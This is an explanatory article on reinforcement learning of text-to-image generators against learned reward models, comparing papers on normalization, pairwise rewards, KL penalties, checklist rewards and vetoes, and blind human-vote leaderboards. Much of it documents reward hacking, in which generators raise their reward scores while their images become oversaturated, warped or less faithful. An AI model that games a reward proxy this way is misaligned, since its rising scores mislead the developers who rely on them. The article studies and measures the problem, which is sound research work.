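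If these were HPSv2 scores with a learned factor of 100, the Bradley–Terry formula would give image D a 51.5% chance of beating image A in the close group and a nearly 100% chance in the spread-out group. But the training program pushes the generator equally hard in both cases.

### Pref-GRPO's explanation of reward hacking

Reward models often give nearly equal scores to similar images from the same prompt, and normalization turns these tiny gaps into large advantages. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this effect an "illusory advantage" in *Pref-GRPO* and consider it a root cause of reward hacking.

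Random errors in the score gaps should largely cancel over thousands of groups, but a consistent bias doesn't. If a reward model scores the more saturated images slightly higher in every group, normalization turns that small bias into a strong push towards saturation.

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts with HPSv2 as the reward. The score kept rising, but around step 160 the images started to become severely oversaturated. Under UnifiedReward, the images more gradually became unnaturally dark in style. Wang and colleagues attribute the earlier degradation under HPSv2 to its smaller spread of scores within a group. That is plausible, but the two reward models also differ in size and training data, so the cause can't be isolated from this comparison.

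According to *CANDOR* (2026), Flow-GRPO's code subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which covers many prompts. If the two groups in the example made up one batch, image D's advantage would be about 0.007 in the close group and 1.8 in the other. The formula in *Pref-GRPO* uses each group's own standard deviation, but the paper's experiments ran on Flow-GRPO. If they used Flow-GRPO's code unchanged, the effect in the example can't explain the collapse at step 160.

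### Pairwise rewards

Pref-GRPO replaces scores with comparisons. A judge model compares every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is the share of the other images that it beats. A group of eight images takes 28 comparisons, and an image that wins five of its seven gets a reward of 0.71. The method then normalizes these win rates as it would scores.

Because of this last step, pairwise rewards don't remove the amplification. If the judge ranks images A to D in the same order as the scores, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. After normalization, the advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

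Using win rates reduces the influence of unusually high scores. If image D scored 0.3100 instead of 0.3016, its score-based advantage would rise to 1.73 and the other three would all be between −0.5 and −0.7, with little difference between them. With win rates, the advantages would stay the same because the order is the same. A judge that sees both images in a pair may also rank them more accurately.

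The table compares the trained versions of FLUX.1-dev. UniGenBench, the paper's own checklist benchmark, has 600 prompts and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 62.9 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.8 | 59.3 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.8 | 64.9 | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
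| UnifiedReward, scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward, scores converted to win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Pairwise judge (Pref-GRPO) | 69.5 | 70.5 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

In the two UnifiedReward rows, switching to win rates with the same reward model raised both faithfulness scores by less than one point. Wang and colleagues also report much less of the dark drift, but their evidence is a set of sample images. Most of the measured gain came from switching to a pairwise judge, so a better judge may matter more than using comparisons.

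The gain over UnifiedReward scores was also larger on UniGenBench (5.8 points) than on GenEval (3.3 points). The same program generated the training prompts and the UniGenBench prompts, which may have increased the gain on that benchmark.

In another run, the team reversed a random 10% of the judge's verdicts, and the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.5 to 67.9. The method therefore tolerates random mistakes, but this run didn't test a judge with a consistent bias. For groups of eight images, computing the rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3.

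### Janus-Pro with four different rewards

In January 2026, Hong and colleagues published the broadest comparison of rewards. They trained Janus-Pro, which builds an image piece by piece, much as a language model writes text. Four runs of about 3,000 steps used different rewards: HPSv2, which the paper calls HPS; Grounding DINO, an object detector; ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt; and a combination of HPS and Grounding DINO.

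| Training reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Typical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic predictor | Detector, ORM | Vivid backgrounds, oversaturated colours, poorly placed objects |
| Detector | Detector | HPS, aesthetic predictor, DeQA (image quality) | Simple scenes centred on the requested objects |
| ORM | ORM | HPS, aesthetic predictor, DeQA | Simple scenes centred on the requested objects |
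| HPS and detector | Both, more moderately | None singled out | Still oversaturated |

PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward showed no consistent rise in any run. In the HPS run, the measures began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. Every reward also led to structural flaws, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. None of the four rewards specifically penalizes these flaws. The test with 202 image pairs showed that HPS can't reliably distinguish a clean image from a flawed one.

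These results look like clear reward hacking, but results on a separate benchmark, WISE, are more favourable. Its prompts require some knowledge. For example, "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should produce mooncakes. GPT-4o rates each image on consistency with the prompt (70% of the total score), realism (20%) and aesthetics (10%). Hong and colleagues tested versions of Janus-Pro with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and repeated each run with an added reward from ArtifactReward, their detector of visual flaws.

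| Training reward | 1B | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.278 | – | 0.469 | – |
| HPS | 0.359 | 0.380 | 0.451 | 0.488 |
| Detector | 0.329 | 0.382 | 0.469 | 0.494 |
| ORM | 0.370 | 0.396 | 0.485 | 0.512 |
| HPS and detector | 0.379 | 0.401 | 0.516 | 0.523 |

HPS training raised the smaller model's score from 0.278 to 0.359. The gain went beyond brighter colours, since consistency rose from 0.242 to 0.296 and realism from 0.355 to 0.452. In the larger model, HPS training raised aesthetics but lowered consistency and realism, so the total score fell.

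Training against HPS may improve a weak generator's images more than a stronger one's, because HPS often can't detect the stronger generator's remaining faults. However, two sizes of one model are weak evidence for a general rule. The smaller model's result does show that a generator can score lower on some faithfulness measures and still improve on another.

Adding ArtifactReward raised the total score in every case, mostly by improving realism. In the larger model trained with HPS, realism rose from 0.475 to 0.661 while aesthetics fell from 0.653 to 0.582, which fits the less saturated colours that Hong and colleagues describe. Scores also rose in every configuration on a second benchmark with different automatic judges. Neither benchmark used human votes, so it is uncertain how many visible flaws disappeared.

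### Preference rewards and faithfulness in the Arena-T2I Hard runs

Ban and colleagues trained two generators on 10,000 prompts from a public voting site and tracked the results on another 1,000. During training, Qwen3.5-27B computes their faithfulness reward, a checklist score with dependencies.

Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 for 1,000 steps raised its HPSv3 score by 33% but lowered its faithfulness by about 14%. Training on the checklist raised faithfulness by 8% but didn't improve HPSv3 or PickScore. The trade-offs were smaller for FLUX.1-dev after 1,250 steps. Training on PickScore lowered faithfulness by 1.1%, and training on the checklist raised faithfulness by 6.8% but lowered PickScore by 2.5%.

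The percentage changes in different scores aren't comparable, because HPSv3 and PickScore have no meaningful zero. If FLUX.1-dev's PickScore started near 22.4, its average in the Pref-GRPO tests, a 2.5% drop is 0.56 points. The Bradley–Terry formula then predicts that people would prefer the unmodified generator's image 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the score hadn't dropped.

Ban and colleagues also compared the trained generators with the unmodified ones. The table gives win rates on the 1,000 test prompts and checklist scores on Arena-T2I Hard, their benchmark of long user prompts. Gemini 3 Flash judged both. The ensemble adds PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward.

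| Training reward | SD 3.5 Medium, checklist | SD 3.5 Medium, win rate | FLUX.1-dev, checklist | FLUX.1-dev, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.328 | – | 0.446 | – |
| HPSv3 | 0.281 | 32.9% | 0.468 | 50.7% |
| ImageReward | 0.331 | 32.8% | 0.425 | – |
| PickScore | 0.353 | 52.2% | 0.463 | 60.8% |
| Ensemble | 0.322 | 38.2% | 0.461 | 51.0% |
| Checklist and PickScore | 0.405 | 60.9% | 0.529 | – |

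Training against HPSv3 made Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium less faithful on these harder prompts but made FLUX.1-dev slightly more faithful. The effect of a reward therefore depends on the generator and training settings, so one run can't show whether a reward is safe or harmful in general.

HPSv3 predicts human choices better than PickScore on most test sets, but it was the worse training reward for both generators by win rate.

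### Why Ban and colleagues normalize each reward separately

The last row of the table comes from a combined reward. Ban and colleagues combine the rewards with a method called GDPO, which calculates a separate advantage for each reward and then adds the advantages. The simplest method is to add the two rewards and normalize the sum, but the reward that varies more within a group then largely decides the result.

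An invented group of four images shows the difference:

| Image | PickScore | Checklist score | Advantage from the sum | Separate advantages, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23.2 | 0.5 | 1.09 | 0.34 |
| B | 22.8 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 1.45 |
| C | 22.4 | 0.7 | −0.22 | 0.55 |
| D | 22.0 | 0.5 | −1.53 | −2.34 |

Image A has the highest PickScore but shows only half of what the prompt describes. The plain sum pushes the generator hardest towards A, because PickScore varies about four times as much as the checklist score in this group. Normalizing the two rewards separately gives them equal influence and favours image B, which scores well on both.

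With this method, FLUX.1-dev's faithfulness rose by 10.5% and its PickScore by 3.5%. The faithfulness gain was larger than in the run that trained on faithfulness alone.

That result doesn't show that separate normalization was necessary. Ban and colleagues tested this by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium twice on the same two rewards, once with separate normalization and once without. The version with separate normalization won 51.3% of comparisons on 1,000 prompts, a lead that could easily be due to chance.

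On faithfulness alone, the plain sum won 57.2% to 42.8%, but a program extracted these verdicts from the judge's written reasoning and could not classify 30 to 40% of them. The plain sum may have won because some training programs divide PickScore by 26 before using it. In the example, this would make the checklist score vary more than PickScore and dominate the sum. The main benefit of the combined reward may be that it measures both qualities, with separate normalization making their balance easier to control.

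The dependencies between checklist items also made a difference. When Ban and colleagues ignored them, so that an image could still earn credit for the colour of a missing object, the resulting generator won 45.8% of comparisons with the full version.

### A penalty for leaving the original model

*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) recommends penalising a generator for departing from the original model, to keep it from drifting towards images that the reward model can't score reliably. The usual penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. At each step of a flow sampler, the two models' distributions are bell curves of the same width, so the penalty depends on the squared distance between their centres. A setting called β controls the penalty's strength.

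*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) provides the best direct comparison. Zhang and Liu tested two public versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, both trained with GenEval's detector as the reward, one with the KL penalty and one without. They generated 32 images for each of GenEval's 553 prompts and accepted an image only if it showed exactly the requested number of objects.

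Training raised the average success rate from 51% to 91% with the penalty and to 92% without it. But the version trained without the penalty gave every image the same pale background and made nearly identical compositions from different starting noise. Its success rate fell more than 10 points below the original model's on ten prompts, while the version trained with the penalty fell that far on one. For "a white sandwich", the success rate was 28% before training, 84% after training with the penalty and 3% after training without it.

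*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports that the penalty slows the rise in reward, but that runs with and without it show similar hacking once they reach the same score. This conflicts with Zhang and Liu's result, in which nearly equal scores came with very different images. Zhang and Liu's result is stronger evidence because they give counts over hundreds of prompts, while Liang and colleagues describe what they saw in the images. The strength of the penalty could also explain the disagreement.

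The KL penalty doesn't guarantee protection. Ban and colleagues set its weight, β, to 0.01 in their runs on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and training on HPSv3 still lowered faithfulness by 14% in one of them. Their FLUX.1-dev runs had no KL penalty and showed smaller trade-offs.

The penalty also restricts useful changes. In *iADD* (2026), a version with the penalty resisted hacking better but balanced reward and diversity less well than the paper's own method. *GARDO* (2025) reports that the usual penalty slows learning and limits exploration. It applies the penalty selectively, depending on how uncertain the reward is.

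### Selecting images instead of training

Zhang and Liu also measured how much of the gain from training they could get without changing the generator. They used the same detector to pick the best of eight images from the original model. This recovered 73% of the gain overall, and 90% when they left out prompts about spatial relations.

For spatial relations, selection recovered only 41%. The original model put objects in the right positions in 16% of its images, and the version trained with the KL penalty did so in 94%. On 31 of the 100 relation prompts, the original model failed in all 32 attempts, while the trained version succeeded 93% of the time on average. Some of the gains from reward training therefore seem to be new abilities, though the detector that supplied the reward also scored these images, and no person checked them.

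Selection takes more compute each time someone generates an image, but it avoids the loss of variety that training causes. Even with the KL penalty, training reduced the average difference between images from the same prompt by a third. Part of that decline is harmless, because training removed most of the failed images, which differ from one another in many ways.

### Early stopping

Another simple defence is to stop training before the damage becomes serious. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained a generator on CLIP similarity alone and recorded its HPS score along the way:

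| Training steps | Change in CLIP similarity | Change in HPS |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03% | 0.00% |
| 200 | +3.40% | −0.08% |
| 300 | +6.56% | −2.58% |
| 400 | +7.27% | −2.78% |

Stopping at step 200 would have kept almost half the gain in CLIP similarity with hardly any loss in HPS, but developers couldn't tell this from the CLIP curve alone. In the Pref-GRPO experiment, the HPSv2 score also kept rising while the images deteriorated. Early stopping works only if developers have a second measure that detects the damage or look at the images often enough.

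Ba and colleagues point out that stopping training early doesn't remove the cause of reward hacking. They use a vision-language model to look for early signs of hacking. When the model finds them, the program drops the reward responsible and resumes training from an earlier checkpoint of the generator.

### Combining several rewards

A second reward helps most when it penalizes the flaws introduced by the first. Liang and colleagues found that training on GenEval alone produced the right objects but simplified or missing backgrounds, and that adding HPS restored richer scenes. The combination delayed the shortcuts but didn't prevent them in long runs, so they recommend early stopping. Hong and colleagues got steadier scores by combining HPS with a detector, but the images were still oversaturated.

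Adding more rewards of the same kind can make a generator worse. A generator trained against Ban and colleagues' ensemble of four preference models lost to unmodified Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in 62% of comparisons. If all four models give higher scores to the same bright colours or polished look, combining them reinforces that bias.

An average can also hide how few images improve on every reward. Ba and colleagues report that, with two rewards, 48% of their method's images beat the original generator's on both. With four rewards, 17% did so on all four. If each reward were an independent coin toss, the figures would be 25% and 6%, so the method does better than chance, but most images still failed to improve on at least one reward.

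### When the other measures share the same bias

The measures that researchers track during training are usually proxies too. In the Pref-GRPO experiment, training on HPSv2 raised PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor's score even though the images became oversaturated. Someone who tracked only these three scores would have concluded that the training worked. UniGenBench and GenEval scores fell, which indicated a problem, but those benchmarks measure faithfulness to the prompt, so their scores would not have reflected the oversaturation if the images' contents had stayed correct.

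Agreement between scores is weak evidence when the reward models were trained on similar data or built from the same model. HPSv2, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor all build on CLIP, and HPSv2 and ImageReward both tend to score more saturated photographs higher. Disagreement can also mislead. When training Janus-Pro against ArtifactReward lowered the aesthetic ratings of its images, some of the drop may have come from removing garish colours.

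General judge models are a more independent check, but their judgments can also be inaccurate. Ban and colleagues collected 1,899 human votes comparing their combined-reward version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with six alternatives. The combined version won all six comparisons with both human voters and Gemini 3 Flash, but by different margins. It won 95.5% of human votes and 77.5% of Gemini's against the version trained on ImageReward, and 55.9% of human votes and 60.9% of Gemini's against the unmodified generator.

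## Blind human votes as an outside check

Automatic measures can share a reward model's biases, so human votes are a useful check on a trained generator, provided the voters don't know which generator made which image. Two public leaderboards collect such votes continuously. One is run by Arena, formerly LMArena, which grew out of a site for comparing chatbots, and the other by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. On both, a voter sees two images made from the same prompt, picks one, and only then learns which generators made them.

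### From votes to ratings

Arena originally used the Elo system from chess, which gives recent votes more weight, so a rating depends partly on the order in which votes arrive. LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, announced in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) a switch to the Bradley–Terry model, which fits all the votes at once and gave much more stable ratings. LMArena's open-source program *Arena-Rank* now computes the ratings. Artificial Analysis also fits a Bradley–Terry model.

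Both sites print the result on an Elo-like scale:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^−((rating of A − rating of B)/400))

This is the same formula that reward models use, with the scores multiplied by about 174. A lead of 100 points predicts that people will prefer A 64% of the time, and a lead of 200 points predicts 76%. The program finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, so it can compare two generators that were never paired in a vote by using their results against shared opponents.

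Voters can call a tie, so a predicted 60% for A doesn't have to mean that A wins six matches in ten. If a tie counts as half a win, 60% could mean 55% wins, 10% ties and 35% losses. Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena* counts ties separately from wins and losses.

The "±" next to a rating is a 95% interval for sampling error. In Arena's overall table of 3 June 2026, a generator with 2,509 votes had an interval of ±11, and one with 782,746 votes had ±3. Arena also gives each generator a rank spread, which is the best and worst rank it could hold based on all the generators' intervals. The generator in 23rd place in June had a spread from 18th to 26th.

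These intervals don't cover errors that more votes wouldn't fix, such as voters' shared preference for attractive faces. They may also be slightly too narrow. According to Artificial Analysis' *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, the calculation treats every vote as independent, although votes by the same person or on the same prompt may be related.

### Who votes, and on which prompts

Anyone can vote on Arena, as often as they like. Arena's *FAQ* describes the voters as AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. Voters submit their own prompts, as Pick-a-Pic's users did.

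Some of those prompts ask for something the generator can't make, such as a résumé, a video, or changes to a picture that the person hasn't uploaded. Arena uses a language model to remove these prompts, which are about 15% of the total. When Arena recalculated the ratings without them, strong generators moved up and weak ones moved down.

Removing votes on meaningless prompts can change scores even when the generators stay the same. Suppose one generator wins 70% of votes on sensible prompts, which corresponds to a lead of 147 points. If 15% of all votes are on meaningless prompts and split evenly, its overall win rate falls to 67% and its lead to 123 points. Removing those votes restores the 24 points, so scores from before and after such a change are not comparable. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records another change on 26 October 2026, when image comparisons from the site's agent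 mode began to count.

Overall rankings also depend on the mix of prompts. About 43% of Arena's prompts ask for photorealistic or cinematic images and about 10% for 3D work, though some categories overlap. In January 2026, Qwen-Image-2512 ranked 13th overall but sixth for portraits. FLUX.2-dev, a public generator from Black Forest Labs, did well on commercial design and text but poorly on portraits.

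Artificial Analysis controls more of the process. It screens its evaluators, requires them to spend a minimum time on each image, and shows them short hints about what the prompt is testing. Its staff curate the prompts, all in English, to evenly cover ten uses and nine capabilities, including layout, text rendering and anatomy. These controls make its votes less like the spontaneous choices of ordinary users, but probably more sensitive to whether an image follows a complicated prompt.

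Every month, Artificial Analysis retires prompts on which the higher-rated generator doesn't win more often than chance would explain. This removes uninformative prompts, but also prompts on which weaker generators have caught up. It therefore tends to spread the ratings apart and preserve the existing order.

The choice of voters and prompts can change a ranking substantially. In the June 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which still used votes from the public, HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 was level with GPT Image 1.5 at 1265. By late September, with screened evaluators, it was 85 points behind, which predicts that people would prefer GPT Image 1.5 in 62% of comparisons. Newer generators can't explain a change in the gap between these two models. But the prompts and the statistical method may also have changed, so the voters alone may not explain the shift.

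### Latest standings

The most recent Arena list here covers only prompts in the art category and is based on 953,510 votes for 88 generators. The Artificial Analysis list covers all its prompts.

| Place | Arena, art prompts, 29 November 2026 | Artificial Analysis, all prompts, 29 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, 1422 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst (max), 1195 ± 9 |
| 2 | GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst (medium), 1418 | GPT Image 2.5 Flare (max), 1189 ± 9 |
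| 3 | GPT-Image-2.5 Flare, 1391 | GPT Image 2 (high), 1171 ± 9 |
| 4 | MAI-Image-2.7, 1376 | Grok Imagine Image 2.0, 1153 ± 11 |
| 5 | GPT-Image-2 (medium), 1375 | MAI-Image-2.6, 1148 ± 10 |

OpenAI's generators hold the first three places on both lists, but the order among them is less certain. The leader is ahead of second place by 4 points on Arena and 6 on Artificial Analysis, and either margin corresponds to an expected win rate of only about 51%.

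The two columns use different zero points, so 1422 on Arena isn't better than 1195 on Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis sets FLUX.2-dev at 1000, while the same generator scores between about 1130 and 1150 on Arena.

On Arena's overall list of 3 June 2026, a generator from OpenAI ranked first with a score of 1384 ± 6, and one from Reve ranked second with 1280 ± 11. By 10 August, MAI-Image-2.6 had taken second place overall, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026).

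### Arena scores and faithfulness

Ban and colleagues compared eleven commercial systems' Arena ratings with their checklist scores on Arena-T2I Hard, the benchmark of long user prompts. They write in the abstract that high arena rankings fail to predict faithfulness, but in the body they more cautiously call rank a weak proxy. The table adds ratings from Artificial Analysis, which may have tested slightly different versions of some systems.

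| System | Checklist score | Arena score | Arena place among the eleven | Artificial Analysis rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.855 | 1244 | 1 | 1100 |
| Grok Imagine | 0.849 | 1170 | 3 | 1020 |
| GPT-image-1.5 | 0.796 | 1242 | 2 | 1105 |
| Recraft V4 | 0.787 | 1109 | 10 | 983 |
| Wan 2.6 | 0.768 | 1132 | 7 | 1015 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.768 | 1152 | 4 | 986 |
| GPT-image-1 | 0.722 | 1115 | 9 | 1010 |
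| Imagen 4 Ultra | 0.680 | 1148 | 6 | 997 |
| Imagen 4 | 0.659 | 1130 | 8 | 910 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 0.609 | 1151 | 5 | 944 |
| Ideogram v3 | 0.523 | 1049 | 11 | 897 |

The rank correlation between the checklist and Arena scores is about 0.65. In 40 of the 54 pairs of systems with different checklist scores, the system with the higher Arena score was also more faithful. Arena rank therefore predicts faithfulness in this group, though far from perfectly.

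With only eleven systems, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.05 to 0.9, so the true relation could be very weak or very strong.

Two systems account for most of the disagreement. Recraft V4 is fourth on the checklist but tenth of the eleven on Arena, and HunyuanImage 3.0 is tenth on the checklist but fifth on Arena. Without them, the correlation would be 0.89, although removing the two worst outliers would raise any correlation. The paper says Recraft climbs from 29th to fourth, which exaggerates the contrast because 29th is its place on the whole leaderboard and fourth is its place among the eleven.

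Ban and colleagues suggest that people sometimes put aesthetics above fine details of the prompt. That is plausible, but the two rankings also use different prompts, since an Arena score covers everything users ask for and the checklist covers only unusually long requests. A generator that follows short prompts well but long ones poorly could rank differently on the two even if voters cared only about faithfulness.

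With the Artificial Analysis ratings, the correlation rises to about 0.83, perhaps because its prompts and hints direct attention to difficult details. Recraft V4 also beats HunyuanImage 3.0 in these ratings, by 39 points. But a second entry for HunyuanImage 3.0, served through Tencent's own cloud, scores 985, level with Recraft. With that entry, the correlation is 0.78. The two HunyuanImage entries differ by 41 points, so how a company serves a generator can matter as much as which generator it is.

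### A recipe with checklists and vetoes

A leaderboard can also test whether people notice an improvement from reward training. For *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (October 2026), researchers affiliated with Arena trained two strong public generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4, and entered the trained versions in Arena's live vote.

Their preference reward came from either PickScore or the Arena reward model. The Arena model learned from about 5 million votes cast on the site between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators. It adds a scoring layer to Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model. During training, the team slightly altered the images' brightness, contrast and colours and added noise, so that the model would rely less on such features.

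The team also added a checklist for faithfulness, with about 18 questions per prompt, and a second checklist for unwanted additions. The second applies only to strict prompts, which specify the image closely. "Top down pixel trader space ship with no background" is strict, while "cat in red moccasins" leaves the generator free to add scenery. A language model classified 3,140 of the 10,000 training prompts as strict. On a sample of 400 prompts, its classifications agreed with human labels 89.5% of the time.

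The program normalizes the three rewards separately and adds them with equal weight. With the Arena reward model, applying the second checklist to every prompt instead of only to strict prompts lowered the win rate over the unmodified FLUX.2-dev from 64.2% to 60.5%, as judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash. In one image, the stricter version flattened the background to plain white.

The team then examined 205 images in which the trained generator had done badly and found two recurring faults. The generator added unrequested, garbled text, and it drifted towards photorealism when the prompt named another style, such as a storybook illustration. The team wrote a detector for each fault. The text detector checks a single image, but style drift is hard to judge from one image, so the style detector compares the trained generator's image with the original generator's image for the same prompt.

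When a detector finds a fault in an image, it cancels any positive preference reward. For example, an image with normalized rewards of 1.5 for preference, 0.2 for faithfulness and 0.1 for avoiding additions would normally total 1.8, but a veto reduces the total to 0.3. A veto doesn't change a preference reward that is already negative, and passing the detector adds no reward.

Giving a generator points for passing a detector creates another score it can exploit. When the team did this instead, Gemini's win rate fell from 63.5% to 52.6% with the Arena reward model and from 57.1% to 41.9% with PickScore.

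In the last step, the team averaged the weight changes from two training runs, one without vetoes and one with them. Of 1,000 test prompts, the version trained without vetoes clearly lost to the original generator on 204 and the version trained with them on 234, but only 92 prompts were in both groups.

### Results according to two judge models

The table gives win rates over the unmodified FLUX.2-dev on those 1,000 prompts. Each has a 95% margin of about 2.5 points.

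| Training reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash, Arena reward model | Gemini 3.5 Flash, PickScore | GPT-5.4, Arena reward model | GPT-5.4, PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% | 41.7% | 51.7% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 53.7% |
| Both, and avoiding additions | 64.2% | 58.1% | 56.1% | 61.1% |
| All three, with vetoes | 63.5% | 57.1% | 56.7% | 58.5% |
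| Average of the last two versions | 66.0% | 62.6% | 57.2% | 62.3% |

Training on preference alone produced no clear gain in any column, even with a reward model built from millions of recent votes. During these runs, the reward kept rising while the win rate for faithfulness fell below 50% and kept falling. Training on faithfulness alone did even worse, with a win rate of about 37% from both judges.

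The judges disagree about which preference reward is better. Gemini favours the full recipe with the Arena reward model by 3.4 points, while GPT-5.4 favours the version with PickScore by 5.1. The results therefore don't show that 5 million new votes produce a better training reward than PickScore, which was trained in 2023 on about 584,000 choices.

The full recipe beats preference-only training under both judges, by 15 to 17 points with Gemini and 11 to 16 with GPT-5.4.

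Preference-only training made Ideogram 4 clearly worse. With Gemini as the judge, the trained version won only 26.6% of the time with the Arena reward model and 33.4% with PickScore. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the figures were 28.5% and 40.3%. These runs even included an extra reward for rendering text correctly, because training had been making the model worse at it.

With the faithfulness checklist added, the two judges disagreed on whether training had improved Ideogram 4. With the Arena reward model, Gemini put the trained version at 40.1% and GPT-5.4 put it at 57.9%. With PickScore, the figures were 52.4% and 45.1%. A paper with only one judge could have reported either an improvement or a loss. After the team added the checklist for unwanted additions, all four figures were above 50%, ranging from 52.5% to 62.3%.

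The team also repeated the FLUX.2-dev training with versions of the Arena reward model that had seen fewer votes, using all three rewards but no vetoes:

| Votes used to train the reward model | Win rate according to Gemini |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 53.7% |
| About 100,000 | 60.7% |
| About 500,000 | 61.1% |
| About 5.6 million | 64.2% |

More preference data helped, but most of the gain came from the first 100,000 votes. The next 400,000 made no measurable difference, and the final gain of 3.1 points is close to the margin of error. The versions trained on fewer votes are also earlier checkpoints from the same training run, so they had received fewer updates too.

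On 791 prompts from MMRB2, which was not used in training, the averaged version won 60.1% of comparisons and the preference-only version won 52.7%. The averaged version was again ahead, but by about half as much.

### The live vote

In the live vote, the unmodified FLUX.2-dev scored 1132.8 ± 14 and the averaged version 1202.1 ± 13. The gap of 69.3 points gives

P(trained version preferred) = 1 / (1 + 10^−(69.3/400)) ≈ 60%

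If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the margin for the gap is √(14² + 13²), or about 19 points. The win rate is then between 57% and 62%.

| Generator | Unmodified | Trained | Gain | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev, without vetoes or averaging | 1132.8 | 1190.3 | 57.5 | 58% |
| FLUX.2-dev, averaged version | 1132.8 | 1202.1 | 69.3 | 60% |
| Ideogram 4, without vetoes or averaging | 1204 | 1223.5 | 19.5 | 53% |

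The 12-point difference between the two trained versions of FLUX.2-dev is within the margin of error, so the votes don't show that vetoes and averaging helped. For Ideogram 4, the margins of ±4 and ±13 combine to about ±14 points, which puts the win rate between 51% and 55%. That was enough for first place among the open models on the list of 4 September 2026, but few users would notice the difference.

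The gain for FLUX.2-dev depends partly on which starting score is used. Arena's overall table of 3 June 2026 lists a Black Forest Labs model at 1149 ± 5 that appears to be the public FLUX.2-dev. That score is 16 points above the study's baseline. Measured from it, the gain would be about 53 points and the win rate 58%. Part of the 16-point difference may be chance, since the study's baseline has a wide interval, and part may come from changes to the leaderboard over the summer.

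Either way, people preferred the trained FLUX.2-dev. This is better evidence of a real improvement than any rise in a reward score, because the voters judged new images without knowing their source and would have seen garbled text or oversaturated colours.

The votes are weaker evidence of why the generator improved. The team reports no live result for a generator trained on preference alone, so only the two judge models support the claim that the checklists made the difference. Those judges used written instructions that list faithfulness, text rendering and the match between text and image separately, with a single criterion for overall quality. Arena's voters have no such list, so they may see a smaller gap between the full recipe and preference-only training than the judges did. Entering the preference-only version in the same vote would settle the question. If it were no better than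 the original, about as many votes as the other versions received should be enough to distinguish it from the full recipe.

The choice of checkpoint is a smaller concern. The team saved five checkpoints from each run and reported the one with the best Gemini results on the test prompts, which inflates those results slightly. If all five were equally good, picking the best would add at most about 1.5 points, far less than the measured gains. The live votes came afterwards, so this choice can't have inflated them.

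The team trained each version with only one random seed, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs. The results were in the same direction for two generators and two preference rewards, which is somewhat reassuring, but the gain of 69 points may not be typical.

Arena also had an interest in the outcome. It runs the leaderboard, employs the researchers, and earns money by selling evaluations to AI developers. One of the two preference rewards was trained on its users' votes, and their prompts supplied both the training and test sets. The paper doesn't specify which preference reward the live versions used. If it was the Arena reward model, the generators were trained to match the preferences of the people who later judged them.

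This concern has already come up with language models. In April 2025, Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that a version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard was customized for human preference. Tuning to voters limits how far the result applies to other people, though it isn't cheating if the aim is to please those voters, and the Arena researchers describe their training openly.

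Different groups of voters sometimes judge the same models differently. On Arena's table of 3 June 2026, Ideogram 4 led the apparent FLUX.2-dev entry by 55 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 58%. On Artificial Analysis in September, it led by 11 points, for an expected win rate of 52%. Artificial Analysis did not list either of the newly trained generators. A vote by its screened evaluators could test whether the improvement carries over to different judges and prompts.
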